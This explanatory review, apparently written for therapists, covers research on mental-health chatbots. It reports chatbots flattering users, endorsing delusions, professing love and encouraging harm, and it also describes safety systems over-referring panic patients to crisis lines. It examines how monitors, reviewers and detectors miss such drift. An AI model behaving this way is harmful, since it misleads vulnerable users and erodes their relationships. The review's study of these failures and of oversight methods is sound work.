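The students had asked about everything from statistics to restaurants, and the ten conflicts weren't their own. So a profile can make a chatbot side with the user in a quarrel even if the profile doesn't mention it. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the student. If so, a company could reduce the effect by rewording the instruction. Clinical reviewers have also found memory-driven sycophancy in a live product.

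Longer context alone made some models more sycophantic. When the researchers supplied unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the student, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's results are the least certain because it responded to many of the long contexts with gibberish, and the researchers excluded those responses.

The experiment compared replies with and without context but didn't track them from day to day. It shows that a chatbot can become more agreeable once it has a history with someone, but not that the change is gradual. GPT 5.1's results suggest that the effect is avoidable.

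Lena's therapist could make a rough check of her own. She and Lena could ask the chatbot the same question about the quarrel twice, once as usual and once in a temporary chat that doesn't use memory. They would have to repeat this a few times before concluding much from a difference, because chatbots' answers vary by chance.

### Replaying harmful conversations to newer models

The students' conversations were mostly harmless. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used excerpts from the far more troubling logs that Moore and colleagues had coded earlier, in which users had developed delusions. The test has 589 conversation histories from 18 people, with 12,591 messages in all, and works as follows:

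1. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and picked stretches in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love.
2. They give a new model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and the model writes the next reply.
3. A second language model scores that reply for the behaviour.
4. The researchers discard the reply, go back to the original conversation and repeat the process at the user's next message.

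Every model showed less sycophancy, delusional content, relationship behaviour (such as romance) and encouragement of harm than the original chatbots, but none was free of these behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Original chatbots | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | About 21% |
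| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Encouraging or enabling harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | Under 1% |

The first column makes the newer models look better than they are. The researchers chose these stretches because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so a second attempt would probably look better even from the same model. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet the share of delusional replies fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is fairer, and it still shows a large improvement.

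Progress has been uneven. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, less often than GPT-4o. Anthropic's large Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, gave delusional replies about 70% of the time and encouraged or enabled harm almost as often as the original chatbots.

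A model can also avoid flattery and still respond badly. Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 9.9%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where the researchers looked for this. The original chatbots did so in 25.0% and GPT-5.4 in 63.2%. A therapist who checked Lena's transcripts only for flattery could miss this failure to discourage harm.

The researchers tested the effect of a longer conversation by adding earlier messages from the same log before each stretch. With this added history, GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Most conversations in these logs are far shorter than that.

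Part of this could come from the model imitating earlier bad replies. After adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues still found that each additional 100 messages raised relationship behaviour by about 6 percentage points, raised delusional content by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4.

Sycophancy did not clearly change with length in that analysis, but the result depends on what the researchers included in each category. They counted praise and claims of grand significance as sycophancy, and agreement with a delusion as delusional content. The growth was mostly in content that a therapist would worry about, and the amount of praise may have stayed much the same. A chatbot could compliment Lena as often in May as in March while becoming more likely to agree that her sister is plotting against her.

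The replay method can make a model look worse or better than it would in real use. The user's messages come from the log and don't change in response to the new model, so if the model would have calmed the conversation at the third message, its later scores don't reflect that. The model also has to continue a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, which might not have happened with the new model. On the other hand, the test leaves out memory that carries over between sessions, which many chatbots now have and which Jain and colleagues found could raise sycophancy. GPT-4o did better in the replay than in the original logs, possibly in part because the replay left out this memory. Moore and colleagues therefore think the test may understate the problem in real products, and they warn that a good score doesn't make a model clinically safe.

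The newest models in the test include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. A therapist can't tell from the results how the current versions behave. She also can't assume that a newer model is better on the behaviour that matters for her patient, because models are improving on some behaviours and getting worse on others.

### The same chatbot two months later

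Most tests, including the replays, reach a model through its programming interface, which software developers use to build products. Patients mostly use an app or website, where the company may add instructions and filters. In the Princeton audit, Kirgis and colleagues checked whether models behave the same way in both settings.

The language model Kimi K2 played a user in 14 scenarios involving conspiracy theories, mania or psychosis, and homemade science. It ran each scenario for 20 turns with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into the website by hand. Two of them graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help.

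GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and did somewhat worse on the website. So tests run through the programming interface can overstate or understate the danger of the app that patients use. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

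The audit also found that models with similar averages can follow opposite trends. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall. GPT-4o made most of its referrals early, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 made few at first and more towards the end. A therapist who read only the first few replies would prefer GPT-4o, although it made fewer referrals as the user's delusion persisted.

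The result that most complicates periodic review is that GPT-5 behaved very differently in tests less than two months apart. When an earlier benchmark ran the same scenarios through the programming interface in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's release, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In early October, under the same model name, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. GPT-4o's behaviour hardly changed.

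The reversal was an improvement, but a silent update could also make a chatbot worse. A clinician who reviewed a patient's conversations in August would have had an outdated picture by October, and could not have told from the model's name that it had changed. The researchers compared dates only for the programming interface, so the finding doesn't apply directly to patients who use the ChatGPT website. It matters more for companies that build supervised therapy products on that interface. They can often choose a dated version of a model, which shouldn't change without notice, and repeat their safety tests before moving to a new one.

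The audit is small, and its graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41). It used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next, which means it didn't test the effects of memory. Its twenty-turn conversations were also short compared with those in which people have come to harm.

### Why patients rarely complain

If patients disliked sycophantic replies, they could report the problem themselves. Cheng and colleagues give good reason to doubt that they would.

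They first compared 11 models with people. When users asked for everyday advice or raised other personal questions, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the one most like Lena's situation, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those with the disapproving one, by 1.04 points. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship.

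Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, and in two experiments they were 13% more inclined to return to it. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so Lena may sincerely say yes if her therapist asks whether the chatbot is giving her a balanced view.

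Participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it affected their judgment just as much. A cold, machine-like tone didn't weaken the effect either. A therapist therefore can't rely on a patient's general scepticism about AI, or on the absence of gushing language in a transcript, as a safeguard.

The size of these effects is harder to interpret because the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the participants had done. Some of the difference may have come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves, and affirmation may have added little. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot instead. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person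 more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. Cheng, who also worked on this study, had noticed in the earlier experiments that people often took neutral replies as approval.

This would mean a chatbot that only stays neutral about the quarrel does little to protect Lena, at least in a single conversation. She may need someone to ask how her sister would describe the quarrel.

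### How a rational user can be misled

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether only careless or vulnerable people let a flattering chatbot change their beliefs. The user in the model updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

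She starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion. The more strongly she believes something, the likelier she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies with whatever claim best supports her opinion, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly.
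4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is always honest.

A claim for the falsehood multiplies her odds in its favour by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a claim for the truth divides them by 1.5. If she has heard n more claims for the falsehood than for the truth, the odds are

1.5^n

to 1. Twelve such claims bring her to 130 to 1, or more than 99% confidence in something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π. Even at π = 0.1, significantly more users spiralled than with an honest chatbot, and at π = 1 half of them did.

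In this model, the patient's belief drifts because she voices a slightly stronger opinion, hears support for it and returns with a stronger one still. The chatbot's level of sycophancy, π, stays fixed throughout, and the chatbot doesn't try to persuade her of anything. A therapist who compared how often the chatbot agreed in the first week and the last might therefore find no difference, even though the patient's belief had changed a lot.

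The researchers then forbade the chatbot to lie, so that it could only choose which true fact to mention. This reduced spiralling but didn't eliminate it, and their settings show why. When the user voices the false opinion, an honest chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A chatbot that always picks the more flattering fact can support her whenever at least one of the two facts does:

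1 − 0.6² = 64%

When she voices the true opinion, it supports the falsehood only if both facts do, which happens 0.4² = 16% of the time. If p is her current belief in the falsehood, the share of replies that support it is therefore

0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

This is more than half once p exceeds about 71%. A run of three unlucky facts at the start takes her from 50% to 77%, and after that the chatbot's choices tend to push her further from the truth. A therapist who checked each statement in the transcript would find them all correct, and would have to ask what the chatbot had left out to notice the problem.

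Warning the user also helps only partly. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how much. She spirals far less often, but still more often than with an honest chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery is so obvious that she learns to discount it. A sycophantic chatbot that must be truthful misleads a forewarned user more often than one that can lie, probably because flattery is harder to detect when it relies on selected facts. Therapists can help by explaining sycophancy to their patients, but moderate sycophancy may be harder for them to recognize than the blatant kind.

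Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but this holds only under the model's assumptions. The simulated user hears from nobody but the chatbot for 100 rounds, while Lena can talk to friends, her therapist or her sister. In the first version, the user reasons perfectly but wrongly believes that the chatbot is honest. The simulated conversation is also about a yes-or-no question with evidence that arrives in equal pieces, unlike a family quarrel. The model shows that a spiral can happen without a foolish user or a chatbot that gets worse, but it can't be used to estimate how many patients will have one.

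### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically encourage a delusion in a real patient to see how a chatbot responds, so they use scripts or have a language model play the patient. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes tests in which an invented user's delusion grows stronger over a conversation. In one, the user treated the chatbot as a soulmate and talked about joining it in its world. The chatbot declined the role and responded to the hint of self-harm with crisis contacts. When the user persisted, it urged them more strongly to get help.

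The models did much worse when the danger was implicit. In another scenario, the user asked for help with a commune or retreat that was the beginning of a cult. All the models performed poorly, and at least one gave clear instructions that could have caused harm. This resembles the problem with crisis detectors, because each question sounded ordinary and the harm was in what the questions were leading to.

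*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single-message tests can't detect gradual deterioration. In its script, the chatbot is part of the user's delusion, as often happens in real cases. Because the script is fixed, every model gets the same messages, which makes the comparison fair but also means the user gets worse no matter how good the replies are.

When a language model plays the user, the conversation can become more delusional or less. *AI Psychosis* (2026) used GPT-5 to imitate Reddit users, based on examples of their writing, in conversations with a chatbot. One simulated user described an imagined life that felt more real than her own. By the fifth turn the chatbot wrote that a character called Mira seemed "like someone who's been real all along", and by the seventeenth it agreed that the imagined world felt "unmistakably real". A therapist who saw only one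 of these replies could easily read it as part of a creative writing session. When the chatbot received a running score of how delusional the simulated users' language was and could adjust its replies, that language became less delusional.

But the simulated user may be as agreeable as the chatbot, so the two could escalate together in a way that a person wouldn't. Simulations can also become implausible. In one of the Princeton conversations, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported from an ambulance and finally from hospital while still typing to ChatGPT. GPT-5 responded supportively throughout, with no sign that it had detected how unlikely this was. Such a conversation would score well on a rubric that rewards referrals to help.

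### Following real users for weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week randomised experiment with 1,364 US adults. A control group had no conversations, and the other participants each had 12 with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. They discussed personal problems where approval could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. If satisfaction scores are normally distributed, the average person in the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. A therapist could not notice such a small change in one patient.

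Several feared harms did not appear. Participants in the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt as well understood by them, and were no less willing to admit that they might be wrong. The type of chatbot made no difference to emotional wellbeing over the three weeks, although people tended to feel better straight after a sycophantic conversation. Participants with weaker social ties were no more affected than others on the main measures.

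The chatbot's history was erased after every session, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of accumulated history, which looks most worrying in Jain's results. Even so, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks, and more quickly so with the sycophantic version. Since the chatbot kept nothing from earlier sessions, this growth must have come from the participants. In Chandra's model, too, the user's beliefs change although the chatbot's rate of sycophancy stays fixed.

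Letting people choose their chatbot's style may not help. In a separate experiment, 500 participants tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. If Lena's therapist suggests a more challenging setting, Lena may well switch back.

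These participants were a cross-section of US adults rather than psychiatric patients, and the researchers scheduled their conversations and offered a list of topics. Patients who turn to a chatbot after midnight could be affected more strongly, but they could also benefit more if they have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite three other studies of similar length whose results on emotional wellbeing agree with theirs. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that prolonged use can increase loneliness and emotional dependence. They add that people may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers will read their conversations, and that some participants drop out. The longest controlled study they describe lasted 12 weeks, while many people in the Human Line Project's reports of harm had used a chatbot for far longer.

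## Deployed chatbots: what clinical reviewers have caught

Ibrahim's experiment measured how chatbots affect people, but not whether a clinician could catch a bad reply. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, comes closer to supervised care. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues gave Therabot to 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder and put another 104 on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). After four weeks of daily prompts from Therabot, its users' scores on a 27-point depression scale had dropped by 6.13 points, compared with 2.63 points for people on the waiting list.

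In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) review 21 studies and call the human oversight in this trial the most rigorous, because clinicians supervised every reply. According to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice.

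Accounts differ on when staff read the replies. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. The 13 corrections suggest otherwise, because staff would not have needed to correct a reply they had held back. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Heinz says the team had to be ready to step in, possibly right away, if the software responded badly. That sounds more like very frequent periodic review than approving each reply before it was sent.

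### What 13 corrections can show

About 95% of the people with access used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. Perhaps Therabot rarely wrote anything inappropriate, or perhaps staff caught only some of what it did write. If N is the number of inappropriate replies and s is the staff's sensitivity,

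N × s = 13

If staff caught every case, there were 13 in total. If they did only as well as the physicians in Biro's simulation, who stopped about a third of the faulty drafts, there were about 39. The published counts don't show what share of cases the staff caught. To estimate it, a second team would have had to read the same conversations without knowing what the first team had found.

Jacobson says that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions followed good therapeutic practice. Even if the trial version had reached 99%, the remaining 1% would be about 260 replies, 20 times as many as staff corrected. Many of those could have been clumsy but harmless, so the comparison doesn't prove that staff missed anything. But it does mean that the number of corrections depends heavily on what staff thought worth correcting.

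Researchers haven't agreed on what to count as an adverse event, either. In their review of 21 studies, Olisaeloka and colleagues found none that defined the term for this kind of chatbot. They treat the 13 corrections in the Therabot trial as adverse events, while *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another chatbot, cites the same trial as having had none.

Medical advice from a therapy chatbot is also easy to recognise in a single reply. The published results don't mention corrections for sycophancy or growing dependence. The Star reports that several users told Therabot they loved it. Its developers had trained it to acknowledge this and return to the person's feelings, for example by asking what made them feel that way. A reviewer would probably approve each such reply, even if the attachment was growing from week to week.

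Users spent about six hours each with Therabot, or more than 600 hours in total. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that people could review every interaction outside a trial.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Grow Therapy's chatbot, which the company calls a coach, is far too busy for anyone to read everything. Scult and colleagues report 352,649 conversations over about ten months, or roughly 8,000 a week. They describe three layers of oversight:

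1. Before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions, and the company tests each new version on simulated clients. Versions that pass then run alongside the current one with real clients, so that the company can compare them.
2. During a conversation, the safety system pauses the chat and alerts the therapist if it detects serious danger. If the concern is milder, the coach asks about it. It might ask a client who describes fights at home whether she feels safe there.
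3. After a conversation, an automated evaluator scores it for qualities such as empathy and effectiveness. When the central clinical team chooses what to read, conversations that set off the safety system come first, and unusually long ones get extra attention alongside those with low scores.

Scult and colleagues describe two of the central reviewers' discoveries in some detail. The first was that the safety system was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need. After the company adjusted the thresholds, Scult and colleagues say, unnecessary interruptions fell and the system got no worse at detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either claim. The change matters for therapists too, since false alarms can lead to alert fatigue.

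This team can find false alarms more easily than missed emergencies because each false alarm pauses the conversation, and reviewers look at paused conversations first. A conversation with a missed emergency looks like any other unless the evaluator scores it badly. If the system missed one emergency in every 10,000 conversations, it would have missed about 35 in ten months, but a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have only a 10% chance of including one.

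The second problem the team found was sycophancy. When clients described conflicts with other people, the coach accepted and reinforced their version when it should have helped them think about their own part. The team traced this partly to conversation memory. Over many turns, the coach adopted the client's way of describing the conflict and increasingly copied the client's emotional stance. The company reduced how much earlier conversation the model could draw on, and scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

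This agrees with laboratory evidence that memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic, and it is the best example so far of clinical reviewers catching a problem like Lena's in a product that patients were using. But Scult and colleagues don't report how large the improvement was, how the team established that memory was a cause, or whether the coach became worse at anything else once it had less history.

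### Why a central team could find the pattern

More than half of the 25,000 or more therapists in Grow Therapy's network have at least one client who uses the coach. That is at least 12,500 therapists, so the conversations average 28 or fewer per therapist over ten months. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a company white paper by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, reports that nearly 80,000 clients used the coach in the first five months. The average client had therefore had no more than four or five conversations by the time of the later report.

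Only some of those would be about a quarrel. Suppose that a therapist has read three in which her client complained about someone. A good coach might take the client's side in 30% of such conversations, because the client is sometimes right, while a sycophantic one does so in 60%. The chance that the coach sides with the client at least twice in three conversations is

good coach: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22%

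sycophantic coach: 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 65%

A therapist who sees this happen once can't conclude much from it. A team that reads 100 such conversations from different clients would expect to see it about 30 times with the good coach and 60 times with the sycophantic one, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain.

Central reviewers are also less likely to share a client's opinion of the people in their life. Lena's therapist has heard for months that her sister is controlling. Someone who reads about dozens of sisters, husbands and bosses in a week would begin to doubt that all of them were at fault. If central reviewers suspect they know the cause of a problem, engineers can change the coach and see whether the problem shrinks, while a therapist can only turn the coach off.

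For the same reasons, the team's success doesn't mean it would catch every kind of drift. The coach was doing this with many clients, so the selected conversations probably included several examples. If it had behaved well with nearly everyone but turned one woman against her sister, the selection would probably have contained nothing unusual. Scult and colleagues describe reviewers choosing conversations to read rather than following particular clients for weeks. Lena's therapist still has a better chance than such reviewers of noticing that Lena has changed.

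Scult and colleagues don't say whether they told the affected clients or their therapists what had happened. A shorter memory may improve the coach's messages to Lena next month, but she may already have stopped speaking to her sister.

### How much the evaluator finds

The best support for Grow Therapy's approach is that clinicians confirmed poor quality in flagged conversations at about four times the rate they found it in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues conclude from this that flagging captures a substantial proportion of the problems, but the proportion also depends on how many conversations the evaluator flags, which they don't report.

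Let f be the share of conversations it flags and r the share of unflagged conversations that are poor. The share of flagged conversations that are poor is then 4r. Poor conversations that it flags make up 4rf of the total, and those it doesn't flag make up r(1 − f), so its sensitivity is

4rf / (4rf + r(1 − f)) = 4f / (1 + 3f)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations among them |
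|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

If the evaluator flags one conversation in ten, more than two-thirds of the poor conversations are among the unflagged ones, which reviewers only sample. The rate r cancels out of the formula, so the fourfold figure would be the same whether reviewers found fault with 4% of flagged conversations and 1% of the others, or with 80% and 20%, although the coach would be much worse in the second case.

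Even the ratio is a little uncertain, because Scult and colleagues don't say whether reviewers could see the automated score when they made their own judgment. If they could, automation bias might have inflated the agreement. Clinicians were also less likely to find fault with a flagged conversation when the safety system had already intervened. Scult and colleagues think the intervention had usually fixed the problem, though the evaluator might also score interrupted conversations too harshly.

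The report gives no symptom scores or other patient outcomes. Clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and expressed more motivation in 64.9%. But people in Ibrahim's experiment also tended to feel better straight after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, so we can't tell from these figures whether the coach was helpful or flattering. The white paper calls its own similar findings "early signals, not clinical proof".

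Even Ethan Goh, one of the two authors who don't work for the company, sits on its advisory panel, which it describes as independent. Still, a company that wanted only praise would not have published an account of its product taking sides in clients' quarrels. The two discoveries are credible as examples of what this kind of review can find, but they don't show how much it misses.

### An attempt to count the misses

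Another company, Slingshot AI, tried to measure this directly by auditing its mental health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the audit, and four of its six authors work at Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can offer crisis contacts in its replies, and a separate detector reads the user's messages and displays a banner with contacts when it finds a risk.

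The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model searched each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged a conversation that Ash's detector had not, psychologists read it.

They confirmed 80 conversations with signs of risk that the detector had missed. The detector had caught 456 of the others that the language model flagged. Even if all 456 were real, it had found no more than

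456 / (456 + 80) = 85%

of the real cases in that group. An alert system built on this detector would have told a therapist nothing about the other 80. Fortunately, Ash had offered crisis contacts in 77 of them without the detector's help. The remaining three involved self-harm. In two of those, Ash had given the contacts in another session shortly before or afterwards, which a reader of one conversation wouldn't have known.

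The language model might also have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the software's verdicts. They found signs of risk in six. The language model had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, and Ash had offered crisis contacts every time. Stamatis and colleagues then applied the rule of three, which says that if no failure appears in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n:

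3 / 600 = 0.5%

This figure is very low partly because it is a share of all conversations, and only 1% of them involved any risk. If Ash failed in 0.5% of all conversations, it would be failing in half of the dangerous ones. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. The 77 successes out of 80 make such a poor rate unlikely, but ruling it out would take a much larger random sample.

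For the audit in September, psychologists read any conversation that the language model had flagged at least once in four attempts and the detector had missed. This produced more false alarms than they had time to review, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four. The stricter rule probably missed few additional failures, because none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was a failure.

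One user had invented a code of shapes and colours in which red meant being about to self-harm. When the user later wrote only in code, the detector did not respond, but Ash recognised the meaning and offered crisis contacts, presumably because it still had the user's explanation. A clinician who opened only the later messages would also have missed the meaning. The case also suggests a drawback to Grow Therapy's remedy, since a chatbot with a shorter memory might lose the explanation.

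The audit covers only suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues say that risks such as delusions and mania would need their own tests. Their method also treats each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect sycophancy that builds gradually across conversations, however large the sample.

### When monitors find nothing to stop

Live monitoring has produced some of the most reassuring results. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a close relative of Google's g-AMIE, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Before an urgent care appointment, 100 patients described their problem to AMIE, which then suggested possible diagnoses. A physician watched each conversation over a shared screen and was told to stop it if the patient was in danger, was badly upset by the AI or asked to stop, or if AMIE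 might cause clinical harm.

Physicians did not have to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. By the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. Physicians spoke up in three cases, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming.

Watching a conversation can't reveal everything wrong with it, because some gaps only show up with later information about the patient. When physicians checked the patients' charts eight weeks later, the final diagnosis was missing from AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 10 of 98 cases. This wasn't a failure of supervision, since every patient was due to see a clinician anyway.

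The study excluded mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them. It had to exclude one patient partway through because their real concern turned out to be a mental health problem that the booking hadn't mentioned.

For periodic review, the most relevant result is how often the clinicians who saw these patients next looked at the transcript and summary they received before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they hadn't had a chance to look at either. They returned no survey for the other 38 patients, so they confirmed looking at the material for only 44 of the 98 appointments. These clinicians had volunteered for a study of the chatbot, and each patient had a single conversation. A therapist who had ten conversations to review before each appointment would probably read less of the material.

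*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week pilot by the company Spring Health with 125 users. Its detector was deliberately sensitive and produced ten alerts. A clinician read each flagged conversation within two hours, and none of the ten people needed a call. Some alerts came from talk of death during panic attacks or of loved ones' deaths, much like the false alarms at Grow Therapy. The pilot had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, so there may have been little danger to find. The researchers don't report reading any conversations that the detector did not flag.

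In the student pilot, therapists could monitor the chatbot's exchanges and would be alerted to harmful content, but they received no alerts. This could mean that the chatbot was safe or that the detector didn't work. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin came closer to settling such a question in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, because two team members read transcripts twice a week and looked for missed risks as well as bad replies. But the researchers didn't calculate how often the chatbot's safeguards missed something or raised a false alarm. The transcripts were also anonymous, so the reviewers couldn't use what a therapist would know about the patient.

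Even this much oversight is unusual. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most of the 21 studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Only two, the Therabot trial and a trial of a generative version of the chatbot Woebot, had a formal process for recording adverse events. *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports four instances of undesired behaviour in the Woebot trial, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that crises and safety failures in the other studies most likely went undetected.

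### Reviewing less as confidence grows

Some companies reduce human review once a system seems reliable. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that the company's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they are released and check the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. From January to September 2026, it completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

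The first 250 requests are enough to reveal a common error, but a dangerous error that occurs once in 1,000 requests has only a 22% chance of appearing among them. It has a 71% chance of appearing in the 1,250 requests that physicians see, and they would still have to recognise it.

*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a developer's account of an AI that telephones patients, describes a similar move towards less human involvement. The share of calls that needed a human, either at once or within 24 hours, fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% that August. On its own, this drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed problems. Errors in deciding when to involve a human also reportedly fell, from 0.32% to 0.07%, which favours the first explanation, although the developer classified the errors itself.

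A reviewer can judge a prescription renewal or a phone call soon afterwards because each is a single event. If a company used Utah's schedule for a therapy chatbot, its clinicians could approve the first conversations of 250 patients before the chatbot had enough information about any patient's quarrel to start taking sides.

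## Monitoring methods: what has been tested and what it would add

A clinician who approves a patient's first conversations, or samples a few later ones, judges each one separately. Catching a chatbot that takes Lena's side a little more firmly every week requires measuring the same thing repeatedly and adding up the differences from a baseline. Industrial inspectors do this with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart.

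### Adding up small changes

Suppose software gives the chatbot a weekly score for uncritical agreement, from 0 if it always questions the patient's account to 1 if it never does. The chart keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Here x(t) is the score in week t, the baseline is the score in a normal week, and k is an allowance for deviations too small to matter. A high week raises the total and a low week reduces it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of low scores doesn't hide a later problem. The chart signals when the total reaches a level the clinic chose in advance.

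In an invented example, the score starts at its baseline of 0.50 and rises by 0.02 a week. The allowance k is 0.02 and the alarm level is 0.15.

| Week | Score | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The chart signals in week 6. A rule that reacts only when the weekly score reaches 0.70 has to wait until week 11.

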